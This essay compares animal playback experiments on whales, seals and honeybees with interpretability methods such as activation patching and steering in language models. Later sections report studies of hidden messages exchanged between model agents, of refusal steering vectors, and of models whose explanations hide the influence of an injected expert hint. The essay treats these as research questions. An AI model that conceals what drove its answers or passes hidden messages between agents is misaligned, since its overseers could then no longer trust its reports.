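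Approaches are ambiguous too. North Atlantic right whales approached when a researcher played the sounds of courting groups of their own species, and every whale she could identify was male. When she played the sounds of southern right whales, a different species, females and young animals came as well. Deecke interprets the first response as males looking for a mate and the second as curiosity. A study that counted only approaches would have found the same response to both.

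### When animals don't respond

A lack of response is weak evidence that a signal has no meaning. Sperm whales off Chile showed few consistent responses to playbacks of *codas*, the patterned clicks they exchange. Deecke points out that some playbacks were only 50 metres from the nearest whale, although codas probably carry for kilometres. A whale would normally hear faint codas long before loud ones, so a coda that suddenly starts at close range may not seem real.

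The animals may also respond in ways the researchers don't measure. In Deecke's experiment, harbour seals disappeared from the surface when they heard the calls of dangerous killer whales, but their distance from the speaker didn't change consistently. They had probably fled to kelp or shallow water, which was sometimes closer to the speaker. If the researchers had measured only distance, the results would have suggested that seals ignore their main predator.

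Motivation also changes responses. Subantarctic fur seal pups become more likely to answer an unrelated female the longer their mothers have been away. Pups can recognise their mothers' calls within days of birth, so the likely reason is hunger, since a pup that misses its mother's call may starve. Responses can also differ between colonies of the same species. Among grey seals on the Isle of May in Scotland, pups' calls varied enough to identify individuals, but mothers did not respond differently to their own pups. On Sable Island in Canada, mothers did, so the Scottish result could not be generalised to the species.

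Researchers can make a lack of response more informative with a *positive control*, a sound that should produce a response if the equipment and the animals are working normally. When a team tested whether bottlenose dolphins listen for the noises of fish, they also played dolphin whistles, which they knew would make the dolphins turn. If the dolphins had turned for the whistles but not for the fish noises, faulty equipment or unresponsive animals would have been an unlikely explanation.

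### Observers' expectations

An experimenter's expectations can affect when they start a trial and how they score it. Fischer and colleagues recommend that the experimenter not know which sound will be played, though they admit that this is sometimes impossible. They also advise scoring the video with the sound off so that the scoring is blind.

Animals form expectations too. Once monkeys work out that there is a loudspeaker, they soon stop responding, and they may learn that a person with a camera means a strange noise is coming. Fischer and colleagues therefore suggest mock trials, in which researchers set everything up but play no sound.

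### Thirty-six calls from a humpback whale

On 18 August 2021, a team in Frederick Sound, Alaska, recorded a "whup", thought to be a contact call, from a scattered group of nine humpback whales. The group included Twain, a female at least 38 years old. The next day the team played the recording through an underwater speaker while Twain stayed within 100 metres of the boat for 20 minutes. McCowan, Hubbard and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive bioacoustic playback as a tool for detecting and exploring nonhuman intelligence*, report that they played this one call 38 times and Twain called 36 times. They recorded no whups in the 20 minutes before or the 20 minutes after.

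The first three playbacks came at random intervals. Once Twain had replied, the researchers timed the playbacks by her calls. They decided afterwards how to analyse the exchange, and focused on timing because it was the only part of the playback they could vary. They found that the gaps between Twain's calls were shorter when she was replying directly to the speaker.

McCowan and colleagues also compared how long Twain waited with how long the speaker had waited before her. If the speaker was silent for 9 seconds and Twain then waited 11, the split was 45:55. They counted any split between 41:59 and 50:50 as a match. Observers on deck, who did not know when the call was playing, kept notes on Twain's behaviour. The researchers used these notes to divide the encounter into engagement, agitation (when she gave wheezy blows) and disengagement (when she swam away). They estimated that matches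 were 9.9 times more likely during engagement than during agitation, and concluded that Twain was actively coordinating her calls with the playback.

The timing evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The researchers were adjusting to Twain, so they may have caused some of the matching. The waits would also have matched if both sides had settled into a steady rhythm, even if Twain had paid no attention to the length of the pauses. Breathing may explain the shorter gaps, because a call did not count as a direct reply if Twain had surfaced to breathe just before it, and breathing takes time. McCowan and colleagues repeated this analysis on 1,000 randomised versions of the data, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not rule out breathing.

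As a further control for the turn-taking claim, researchers could replay the whole sequence from Twain's session to another whale, which would hear the same call at the same intervals but could not influence the timing. If its waits matched just as often, matching would not be evidence of coordination.

The count of calls is more convincing. Twain was silent before the playback, called 36 times during it and was silent afterwards, which suggests that the playback prompted her to call. But there was only one whale, one recording and one day. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, 36 replies to one recording provide less evidence than two independent trials, and McCowan and colleagues describe their sample as "an event of 1". On other days, they played 15 archived whups and got no interaction. They suggest that this call may have worked because it came from Twain's group, or even from Twain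 herself, and a later comparison of the sounds pointed to Twain. Twain may also have been unusually curious.

Scientific American's *Can ‘Conversations’ with Whales Teach Us to Talk with Aliens?* called the encounter controversial, and the main dispute is whether it was a conversation. Stated Clearly's *Can whales talk?* points out that ducks also answer hunters' calls and come closer, but nobody calls this a conversation. According to Nautilus, the paper carefully avoids calling the encounter a conversation, although its subtitle contains "conversing" in quotation marks. Fred Sharpe, a co-author, told Nautilus that there was a "mutual sense of being heard".

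The duck comparison is fair, because a hunter can get a reply without knowing what the call means, and so could the team in Alaska. Twain's replies would fit a call meaning "here I am", "who are you?" or a challenge, and her wheezy blows suggest that she was somewhat displeased. The speaker also reproduced the call poorly below 200 hertz, so she was answering an incomplete version of it. McCowan and colleagues call their results preliminary and use the encounter mainly to argue for playback that adapts to the animal.

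### Whether researchers use the remedies

The simplest way to avoid pseudoreplication is to use a new recording for every trial. When that is impractical, researchers can average the responses to each recording and use the number of recordings as the sample size. They can also use a *mixed model*, which estimates how much of the variation in responses comes from particular recordings and animals. Fischer and colleagues caution that such models need enough data, and still advise using as many recordings as possible.

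Some recent studies come close to this standard. *Differential weighting of lion vocalizations and oxpecker alarm calls in giraffes* (2026) had 28 sets of recordings for 35 giraffes and played each set to at most two of them. *Comprehension of own and other species' alarm calls* (2023), a study of sooty mangabeys, ran 112 trials and never played a monkey the same caller twice.

Practice across the field has improved less evenly. Whitehouse, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudoreplication in Primate Communication Research*, found pseudoreplication in 38.6% of papers from 1960 to 2008 and 23.0% of those from 2009 to 2020. The rate fell in observational studies but did not change significantly in experiments. Among the newer papers, about 10% of those that used mixed models had pseudoreplication, compared with about 30% of the rest. Whitehouse and colleagues think the decline may be partly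 a by-product of the models' popularity, since researchers also adopt them for other reasons.

Researchers who know the term "pseudo-replication" may still use too few recordings. *Reactions of wintering passerines to male calls of the European cuckoo* (2024) used three cuckoo recordings and three woodpigeon recordings "to avoid pseudo-replication". Three are better than one, but if responses to the same recording have a correlation of 0.5, three recordings can never provide more information than six independent trials, however many birds hear them.

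## Patching and steering as playback inside a network

Small artificial agents that learn to signal to each other are the easiest networks to compare with communicating animals. As with animals, one agent sends a message and another may respond. But researchers can also read every number inside both agents, replace any message, and rerun the same moment with everything else unchanged.

### Messages that the receiver ignores

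Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of agents to play simple games. In each round, both agents saw a new table of random payoffs, sent each other a one-symbol message, and then acted at the same time. Each agent's reward depended on both actions.

The messages looked meaningful. Lowe and colleagues measured how well an agent's message $m$ predicted its own next action $a$, using a quantity called speaker consistency:

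$$SC=\sum_{a,m}p(a,m)\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

The measure is zero if messages and actions are unrelated, and it rises as messages predict actions better. In games with two actions per agent, it averaged 0.20, significantly more than for random messages. An observer would have thought that the agents were announcing their plans.

The receivers almost entirely ignored the messages. When the researchers swapped one message for another, the receiver's choice stayed practically the same in 89% of test games with two actions and 99.9% of those with eight. The researchers then trained new pairs, replacing every message with a random symbol before delivery so that the messages could not help, and speaker consistency was still 0.20.

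The messages were a by-product of the agents' design. Each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message. Those layers learned to sort situations by the best action, so the messages reflected that sorting. When the researchers gave the agents a separate network for messages, speaker consistency fell to 0.03.

Lowe and colleagues say an agent shows *positive signalling* when its messages are statistically linked to its observations or actions, and *positive listening* when another agent's messages affect it. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes that positive signalling does not guarantee communication, because the receiver may ignore even informative messages. In these terms, the fruit bat classifier measured positive signalling, and playback experiments measure positive listening.

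A probe also measures something like positive signalling, and it too may pick up a by-product of how an earlier layer sorts inputs. Such by-products are probably more common in networks than in animals, because calling uses an animal's energy and may attract predators, while the agents can send messages without any penalty.

### Replacing a message

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained agents that did listen. They do not claim that the agents are conscious. Each of two agents had a private state with three possible values, and had to act on both its own state and its partner's. At every step, each agent could send one of six symbols or stay silent. With messages, the agents were right about their partner's state 91% of the time, compared with 33% (chance) without them.

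Each sender-receiver pair developed its own code. When a receiver got a symbol from its own partner, its probability of the correct state rose from 33% to 80% at the first step. When Wu and Xiao combined senders and receivers from different pairs, the average gain was close to zero, and the gain was negative in 51 of 90 combinations.

In another version of the game, a sender sometimes changed state after sending messages about its old state. The sender also received an echo of its own messages, which was sometimes false. Wu and Xiao let the sender produce an update and replaced only the copy that reached the receiver. The table shows how much the receiver's accuracy fell, on average, across five separately trained pairs when the messages themselves were sent without noise.

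| What the receiver got instead of the update | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Silence | 39 points |
| A symbol that the same sender sent at the same step of another game | 25 points |
| The symbol that the sender had intended for its old state | 14 points |
| The false symbol from the sender's echo | 41 points |

The symbol from another game is a particularly good control because it comes from the same sender at the same stage, so it differs from the real message only in its connection to the current game. Researchers call this a *yoked* control. Replaying the session with Twain, the humpback whale, to a different whale would be another.

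Language models can also exchange lists of numbers instead of text, and researchers have begun to test these channels with similar controls. *Draft-KV* (2026) compares the receiver's accuracy with the right message ($A_M$), with a message generated for a different question ($A_D$), and with no message ($A_R$). Suppose these were 70%, 66% and 60%. The right message would improve accuracy by 10 points ($A_M-A_R$), but only 4 of those points ($A_M-A_D$) would depend on the message fitting the question. A researcher who compared only $A_M$ and $A_R$ would attribute all 10 points to the message's content.

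*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) adds a stricter test, which swaps one entry in a table of facts and checks whether the final answer follows the substituted fact. A receiver that was merely disturbed by the change would be unlikely to produce the particular wrong answer the new fact implies. Still, a successful replacement doesn't show what the message means. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), which swaps symbols in another signalling game, cautions that the effect of a swap does not show that a symbol has a meaning people would recognise.

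### Activation patching step by step

Researchers can make the same kind of replacement inside a single network through *activation patching*, in which they save an activation from one run and insert it into another. They can patch whole layers or individual neurons, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains.

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a language model keeps track of whether a subject is singular or plural. She measures the model's score for "are" as the next word, minus its score for "is", in three runs:

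1. In the *clean* run, the model reads "The dogs near the gate". She saves its activations, and the measure is 3.0.
2. In the *corrupted* run, it reads "The dog near the gate", and the measure is −1.0.
3. In the *patched* run, it reads "The dog near the gate" again, but at layer 5 she replaces the activation at "dog" with the one she saved at "dogs". The later layers then compute as usual, and the measure is 2.2.

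The normalised effect is the share of the original difference that the patch restores:

$$\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}=\frac{2.2-(-1.0)}{3.0-(-1.0)}=0.8$$

A value of 0 means the patch made no difference, and a value of 1 means it completely restored the clean result. Values outside this range are possible.

Patching an activation into the corrupted sentence is like playing a recorded alarm call when there is no leopard. The plural noun that usually causes "are" is absent, and only the recorded activation is present. The result still doesn't show whether the activation matters because it carries "plural" or because it carries something specific to "dogs". As in an interchange test, the researcher could patch in activations from "cats" and "cat". If plurality matters, "cats" should restore the effect and "cat" should not.

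The ratio becomes unreliable when the clean and corrupted scores are close. If they are 0.1 and 0, a patch that moves the measure to 0.5 has a normalised effect of 5. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied a ratio of the same form. It measures how well a *circuit*, a small set of connections inside a network, reproduces the whole network's behaviour. A perfect circuit scores 1, but for one sentence the score was off by about 20. They found that such extreme values usually came from sentences on which the full network's clean and corrupted results barely differed. Reporting the raw change alongside the ratio would make these cases easy to spot.

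### Steering

In *steering*, researchers add a chosen vector to an activation:

$$h'=h+a\,v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is the vector and $a$ is the strength. Researchers often compute $v$ by taking the average activation on one set of texts, such as harmful requests that the model refuses, and subtracting the average on another, such as harmless requests that it answers. If adding $v$ makes the model refuse to give a cake recipe, the vector is enough to cause a refusal without a harmful request.

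| Playback | Activation patching | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded call | Activation from the clean run | Vector $v$ |
| Volume | Set by the clean run | Strength $a$ |
| Listener with no leopard nearby | Later layers in the corrupted run | Later layers in an ordinary run |
| Control sound | Activation from a third run | Another vector that makes an equally large change |
| Looking up, fleeing or calling back | Change in the scores for the next word | Change in the text that the model writes |

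A patched activation is recorded from a real run of the network, while a steering vector built from averages is more like the synthetic tinkerbird songs and may be a pattern that the network never produces on its own.

Playback to a network avoids some of the difficulties of playback to animals. Networks do not habituate, because every run starts afresh. Researchers can also run the same sentence with and without the patch, so that the network and the situation match exactly.

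A trained network is in some respects like a single animal, because another network with the same design and training data but different random starting numbers may work differently. Wu and Xiao therefore treated each separately trained pair of agents as one data point, although they ran thousands of games with each pair. They also reported no significance tests for their 90 mixed combinations, because these reused the same agents. Training a large language model ten times would be extremely expensive, so most patching results apply only to the particular models tested.

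### A thousand prompts from four templates

To get enough prompts for a patching experiment, researchers often fill in the blanks in templates such as "The [noun] near the [noun]". If 1,000 prompts come from four templates, each template contributes 250. With a correlation of 0.5 between results from the same template, the formula for shared recordings gives

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1000}{1+249\times 0.5}\approx 8$$

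Some standard tasks have even fewer templates. Wu and colleagues used only one for a task in which the model completes a range of years, such as "from the year 1352 to the year 13", though they used 30 for a task on singular and plural verbs. With one template and the same correlation, any number of prompts would provide no more evidence than two independent prompts would.

The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, but Wu and colleagues found direct evidence that templates matter. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, they identified a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences on the verb task. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. In one case, they took a circuit found on one sentence and patched it in another to encourage a plural verb, but the model favoured a singular one.

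Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when researchers repeat the analysis. They calculated overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.56 when they redrew the prompts at random from the same data set and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. The high overlap after paraphrasing seems to contradict the large effect of templates.

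The two findings may be compatible, because Méloux and colleagues built each circuit from averages over a whole data set, while Wu and colleagues looked at individual sentences. An average over several templates can be fairly stable even if the network handles each template differently, and the resulting circuit may not describe how the network handles any one of them.

Analysis settings also changed the results. On the range-of-years task, Méloux and colleagues applied two variants of the same method to a small Llama model and got circuits with 10 and 28 connections. Each circuit's output differed from the full model's on about a fifth of the prompts, but the two circuits shared only three connections, judging by the reported overlap of 0.086. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, warn of a related problem: a network can fit a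 proposed algorithm without using it.

The remedies are the same as for playback, with templates in place of recordings. Wu and colleagues also suggest redefining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. The network's circuits would then determine how prompts are grouped, much as the zebra finches' errors showed how the birds grouped calls.

### Activations outside the normal range

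Researchers can test whether a message matters by setting it to zero. Lowe and colleagues warn that this can make a receiver fail even if the message contained nothing useful, because the receiver may never have been given zeros as input. Similarly, if an elephant runs when a call is replaced with a burst of static, it may be reacting to the static, so its response doesn't show that the call was important.

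Patching can cause the same problem, even though it uses real activations. If researchers replace only part of an activation, they may combine a part that stands for Paris with one that stands for Japan, although no ordinary sentence would produce both. Playing an elephant's call from the wrong place creates a similar mismatch.

*reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, which score the answers of other models. It summarises *Addressing divergent representations* as showing that a substantial share of large patching effects come from circuits that the network does not reach in normal use. The library therefore measures how unusual each patched activation is:

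$$D=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation in ordinary runs and $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary across those runs. By default, the library flags activations with $D$ above 2. It labels a flagged activation "pernicious" if the patch also changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference, and labels it harmless otherwise.

Researchers should choose that threshold carefully, because the typical $D$ of an ordinary activation grows with the square root of its number of dimensions. It is about 28 for a GPT-2 small activation, which has 768 dimensions. They could set a better threshold by measuring $D$ on ordinary activations that they did not use to calculate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. An unusual activation with a large effect isn't necessarily misleading. For example, a monkey that hears a leopard alarm played too loudly may still climb a tree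 because it recognizes the alarm, rather than because of the volume.

Steering strength corresponds to playback volume. A vector that makes a model refuse requests at one strength may make it write nonsense at three times that strength, so a result at a single strength is weak evidence. The effect also depends on the surrounding text. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering often works on some inputs and fails or has side effects on others. It also cites a "refusal" feature, identified in chat-formatted text, that did not carry over to ordinary web pages. Playing Alaskan feeding calls to humpbacks in Hawaii had the same weakness, because it tested the calls outside their original setting.

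### A pathway that is normally silent

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a subtler way patching can mislead. It can happen when researchers patch only one direction within an activation because they think it represents a certain property.

Suppose an activation has just two numbers, $(p,q)$. In ordinary runs, $p$ is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and $q$ is always 0. No later layer uses $p$, but if $q$ were 1, a later layer would make the model write "are". Patching the whole activation from a plural sentence into a singular one replaces $(-1,0)$ with $(1,0)$. The output stays the same because only $p$ has changed.

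Now suppose that the researcher patches only the diagonal direction, which mixes $p$ and $q$ equally. Along this direction the plural activation measures $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the singular one $-1/\sqrt{2}$. Moving the singular activation up to the plural value adds 1 to both numbers:

$$(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1)$$

Since $q$ is now 1, the model writes "are". The network never uses this route in ordinary runs, but the diagonal direction still appears to be where it stores plurality, because the value along that direction differs between singular and plural sentences and patching it changes the verb.

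Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that even sensible and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They argued that the illusions Makelov and colleagues found came from how the directions had been trained and evaluated. The arithmetic of the toy example is sound, so the disagreement is about real networks, where few directions are likely to be completely silent or completely ignored and dormancy is often a matter of degree.

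The toy example suggests a simple check: patching the whole activation as well. If patching the whole activation has no effect but patching one direction within it does, the researcher should suspect a dormant pathway.

### When a patch has no effect

A component can be important even if disabling it barely affects the model's performance. Wang and colleagues' *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found components that copy the right name into the answer. When they disabled these components, others that had contributed little took over, and the model did almost as well as before.

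Patching in both directions helps to detect such backups. Suppose that two components carry the same information. A researcher can put one corrupted activation into the clean run, or one clean activation into the corrupted run:

| How the network uses the two components | One corrupted in the clean run | One restored in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | No change | Full recovery |
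| Both are necessary | Full loss | No change |

A researcher who patched in only one direction would miss the components' role in half of these cases. Real networks often fall between these cases. In GPT-2 small, for example, some backup components contribute only after the main component has failed.

A patch may also have no effect because the researcher chose the wrong layer, word or measure, just as a biologist who records only how far harbour seals are from the speaker can miss that they fled to the kelp. A positive control can at least show that the patching code works. In an ordinary transformer, copying in the whole residual stream from the clean run at every word of one layer must reproduce the clean result exactly, because the later layers then receive the same input. If the normalised effect is not 1, the code has a mistake.

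### Proposed standards of evidence

Several publications from 2026 propose stricter rules for claims about what happens inside networks. The most detailed test, in *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), examines the reasons language models give for their answers. Eftekharizadeh gave each model multiple-choice questions with an added sentence that attributed a wrong answer to an expert. In the three main models, the sentence raised the share of responses choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. But in three of the four models tested, no more than 1.8% of the explanations mentioned the expert's influence.

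When writing their explanations, the models might have used the expert's opinion without mentioning it, or they might have invented a justification from the answer alone. Eftekharizadeh looked for evidence of the first possibility. In the most promising case, a direction in the activations tracked the expert's choice accurately ($R^2=0.95$), and editing the activations along it changed the model's next-word probabilities more than editing them along a random direction with similar geometry.

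Eftekharizadeh then used the same procedure to fit another direction, but shuffled the labels for the expert's choice. The new direction was not systematically related to that choice, yet editing along it produced 61% to 76% of the original effect, so most of the effect did not depend on what the expert had chosen. The random direction was like a burst of noise in a playback experiment, which only rules out that the animal responds to any sound at all. The shuffled direction was more like the control call that the same elephant had addressed to somebody else.

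The study also checks the size of each edit, because two vectors of equal length can change an activation by very different amounts. Removing an activation's component along each vector, for example, can be a large edit for one and a tiny edit for the other. This check weakened the study's only positive result. A fourth model passed the shuffled-label test on one measure, but the test compared edits of unequal size.

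Under Eftekharizadeh's rules, a failed test means only "not established". The model may still use the expert's opinion in another layer or in a form the test cannot detect. Biologists have learned to treat an animal's lack of response to playback the same way.

Barez and colleagues propose a wider set of tests. Researchers would disable the components being tested and compare the damage with the effect of disabling the same number of random components. They would also disable everything else and see how much of the behaviour remains. For steering vectors, they would vary the strength, the wording of the prompts and the random seed, and look for side effects. The survey defines specificity as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on all the behaviours tested. If a vector reduces refusals by 40 points, arithmetic accuracy by 6 and politeness by 4, its specificity is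 $40/50=0.8$.

That score depends heavily on which behaviours the researcher includes. Leaving out arithmetic would raise it to 0.91. The vervet classifier's high accuracy likewise depended on leaving out fight calls. A demanding test should include the behaviours that most resemble the target. For refusal, these include expressing doubt and asking for clarification.

Lee and colleagues argue more generally that claims about networks should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes it output the masculine Spanish article "el" for an English sentence about a doctor. If every doctor in the test data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". Patching it would change the article in either case. Only new examples, such as a sentence about a male teacher, can distinguish a biased model from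 one that marks the person's gender.

### Which playback controls are routine

Two of these publications comment on current practice. Méloux and colleagues write that researchers seldom report how stable their circuits are, and tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 across 100 resampled data sets. Wu and colleagues say that testing for robustness to paraphrasing is not yet standard. The other ratings in the table are inferences from the literature.

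| Playback practice | Counterpart in a network | Current use |
|---|---|---|
| Control sound that closely matches the test sound | Clean and corrupted prompts that differ in one respect | Standard |
| Silence or noise as a baseline | Zero, average or random activations | Common, although zeros may be unnatural |
| Call of the same type with a different addressee | Yoked message, or a direction fitted to shuffled labels | Rare |
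| Many independent recordings | Many templates, each counted as one unit | Rare |
| Check that the sound is natural and at a normal volume | Check on the range of activations and the size of edits | Rare |
| Sound that should certainly cause a response | Patch with a known effect | Seldom reported |
| Plan fixed before the first trial | Measure, layer and success criterion fixed before the final test | Rare |

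Blind scoring matters less in network experiments than in the field, because a program usually calculates the change in output. It still matters when a person or another model judges whether steered text sounds "more honest" or "more cautious".

Some of the rarely used controls would be easy to adopt. A researcher who has just built a steering vector can usually shuffle the labels and rerun the same program to get the control within an hour, whereas a biologist who needs 30 more elephant recordings may need another season in the field.

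## The honeybee dance: a code confirmed by predicting where receivers go

Most playback experiments test whether a signal changes what animals do. The honeybee's waggle dance allows a more demanding test because it indicates a place. Researchers can calculate that place from the dance, post observers there and at other sites, and count the bees that arrive at each.

### Reading a dance

A honeybee that has found good food more than about 100 metres from the hive often dances on the vertical comb, in the dark, when she gets home. She moves forward while shaking her body from side to side, circles back to where she started, and does it again, circling the other way. The shaking part is called the *waggle run*. Other foragers follow her closely and often touch her with their antennae.

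According to *Automatic detection and decoding of honey bee waggle dances*, the average angle of a bee's waggle runs from straight up roughly matches the angle between the food and the sun's compass direction, as seen from the hive. The bee runs straight up the comb if the food lies in the direction of the sun, and 90° clockwise from vertical if the food lies 90° clockwise from the sun. Her runs are longer when the food is farther away.

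To turn duration into metres, researchers train bees to visit feeders at known distances and time their dances. *Do honey bee (Apis mellifera) foragers recruit their nestmates to native forbs* combined two such sets of measurements and obtained

$$D=823.7\,d-226.6$$

where $d$ is the duration of the waggle run in seconds and $D$ is the distance in metres. Suppose that a bee's waggle runs last 1.2 seconds on average and point 40° clockwise from vertical, at a moment when the sun's compass bearing is 150°:

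$$\text{bearing}=150^\circ+40^\circ=190^\circ \qquad D=823.7\times 1.2-226.6\approx 762\text{ m}$$

The food should be about 760 metres away, slightly west of due south. The same study's figure for scatter in dance direction corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10°. At 760 metres, a 10° error shifts the estimate about 130 metres to one side, so the decoder gives a region rather than a point.

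### Dance or smell

The Austrian zoologist Karl von Frisch worked out this code by comparing dances with the locations of feeders. He also found that newly recruited bees turned up near the feeder that the dancers had visited. But the feeder's smell and the dancers themselves were there too, and either may have drawn the recruits.

In the late 1960s, the biologist Adrian Wenner and his colleagues proposed that recruits pick up a scent from the dancer and search for it outside, without using the angle or duration of the dance. They doubted von Frisch partly because recruits took much longer to reach a feeder than a direct flight would. Wenner accepted that the dance contains information about distance, but doubted that bees use it. Even a close correlation between dances and feeder locations could not settle the matter, because both sides expected one.

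In *Honey Bee Recruitment* (1975), James Gould designed an experiment in which the two explanations predicted that recruits would fly to different places. Dancing bees normally treat straight up as the direction of the sun, but if a bright lamp shines on the comb, they treat the lamp as the sun. Gould painted over his dancers' ocelli, three small eyes on top of the head, which made them less sensitive to light. He then used a lamp bright enough for the unpainted recruits to treat as the sun but too dim for the dancers to do so. The dancers measured their angle from vertical, while the recruits measured it from the lamp.

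Suppose the food is 60° clockwise from the sun, so the dancer runs 60° clockwise from vertical. If the lamp is 40° anticlockwise from vertical, the run is 100° clockwise from the lamp. Recruits that use the dance should fly 100° clockwise from the sun and miss the food by 40°, while recruits that search for the dancer's scent should find the food. Gould's recruits went mainly to the places the misread dances indicated.

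Gould's dancers were real bees that had visited the food and smelled of it. The smell can't explain the result, because it would have drawn recruits to the food and away from the predicted site. But the experiment tested only direction, and Gould counted bees as they arrived, so their routes remained unknown.

Harald Esch and his colleagues later misled bees about distance by training foragers to fly through an eight-metre tunnel to a feeder beyond it, Graber reported. Recruits that followed these foragers' dances set off in the right direction but flew too far. Bees judge distance by how much scenery passes them, and the walls of a narrow tunnel pass quickly, so the dancers had overestimated how far they had flown. Recruits tracking a scent would have had no reason to fly too far.

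### A mechanical dancer

Both experiments still used live dancers. In *How honeybees perceive communication dances, studied by means of a mechanical model*, Michelsen, Andersen and colleagues (1992) replaced the dancer with a brass model coated in beeswax, with a piece of razor blade for wings. A computer moved the model and adjusted its angle every three minutes to follow the sun. The model first spent 12 hours in the hive to pick up the colony's smell, because bees were likely to attack it otherwise. It had never visited the food sites, so it could not have brought back their scent. In each experiment, the model and all the baits outside had the same unfamiliar scent, such as peppermint, so scent gave the bees no reason to prefer one bait to another.

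To test direction, the researchers placed eight baits in a ring 370 metres from the hive. On two consecutive days with the same wind direction, the model indicated directions 90° apart. Each day, about 80% of the bees that observers counted were at the bait in the indicated direction, compared with the 12.5% expected from an even spread.

The results for distance were weaker. With seven baits between 100 and 1,500 metres away, 20% of the bees in one experiment and 36% in the other were at least 1,000 metres out when the model indicated 1,500 metres. When it indicated 250 metres, 4% and 7% were that far out. Most bees searched near the hive in every case, whereas most followers of live dancers fly roughly the indicated distance. Michelsen and colleagues suggest that the model may have given conflicting cues. Its wings always vibrated 280 times a second, but live dancers vibrate theirs about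 315 times a second for food 50 metres away and 207 times for food 1,600 metres away.

The researchers could also compose dances that no bee would perform, in order to find out which parts the followers use.

| Conflict within the dance | What the recruits followed |
|---|---|
| Duration of the waggle run indicates 250 m, duration of the return run indicates 1,500 m, or the reverse | Waggle run |
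| Waggle run points one way, the figure of eight points the other | Waggle run, though less accurately than in a normal dance |
| Sound or wagging lasts only a third of the waggle run | Duration of the whole waggle run |
| Wagging in the usual place and sound on the return run, or the reverse | Whichever was on the return run |

Michelsen and colleagues concluded that sound and wagging are largely redundant. The last result is odd, though, because the bees ignored the component that stayed in its normal place.

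In real dances, the return run, like the waggle run, tends to last longer when the food is farther away. *Honey bees communicate distance via non-linear waggle duration functions* notes that biologists have often estimated distance from the duration of the whole circuit, which includes the return run. A decoder built this way can be fairly accurate even though the return run seems to make no difference to the bees.

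The mechanical bee experiments had several weaknesses. Live dancers recruited five to ten times as many bees, and the researchers did not mark individuals, so they may have counted some twice. They ran each type of distance dance only two to four times, and all the bees in a session shared the same weather. Landgraf, Bierbach and colleagues (2018), in *Dancing Honey bee Robot Elicits Dance-Following and Recruits Foragers*, add that the 1992 study neither filmed bees following the model nor tracked their flights, and that scent may have guided bees to the baits. Scent could explain how bees found a nearby bait, but not why most chose the indicated direction.

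### Tracking the recruits

In *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance*, Riley, Greggers and colleagues (2005) put small transponders on recruited bees and tracked them by radar. The bees flew to the area around the feeder and then spent time searching for it. According to *Bees equipped with radar solve waggle dance controversy* (2005), this search explains the late arrivals that had started the dispute.

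The researchers also caught recruits as they left the hive and released them up to 250 metres away. Suppose the feeder is 200 metres east of the hive and a bee is released 250 metres south of the hive. If she is heading for the feeder's scent, she should fly roughly north-east. If she is following the direction given by the dance, she should fly east and end up well south of the feeder. The displaced recruits flew in the direction that would have taken them from the hive to the feeder.

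This is strong evidence that recruits use the dance to set their course. It does not show how much they rely on smell at the end of the flight, when they search for the exact spot.

Landgraf and colleagues used a robot dancer and tracked bees' flights by radar. They trained bees to visit feeders at two sites, A and B, and removed the feeders before the tests. One bee that had fed only at A followed 31 of the robot's waggle runs indicating B, flew to B first, and then looped back to A. Another that had fed at B followed 47 runs indicating C, a site 30° away from B that had never had a feeder. She set off on a course between B and C and then turned towards B. A third bee, which took little interest in the robot, flew to her familiar site on all three tracked flights.

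The radar data cover only eight flights by four bees, and Landgraf and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal. They suggest that the bee on the middle course was averaging her own memory with the dance, as bees sometimes do after natural dances. That is plausible, but an explanation that allows any mixture of the two can fit any course between B and C.

A more recent experiment measured the errors of both dancers and recruits. In *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues (2025) made bees start their flight through a tunnel that took them off course. On leaving the tunnel, the bees immediately turned to correct for the detour. Their average direction was right, but individuals were widely scattered around it. The researchers could also predict recruits' directions from what they had felt while following the dance. Predicting a recruit's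 error from the signal she received is a stricter test than predicting the average direction.

### Revisions to the code

No single formula converts waggle duration to distance for every dance. *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects* reports that the relation is roughly linear, but that its slope varies between environments. This fits the tunnel experiment, because a bee can fly past more or less scenery over the same number of metres. In the recordings on which Landgraf and colleagues modelled their robot, waggle runs for a feeder 230 metres away averaged 0.44 seconds. The calibration above would convert that duration to 136 metres.

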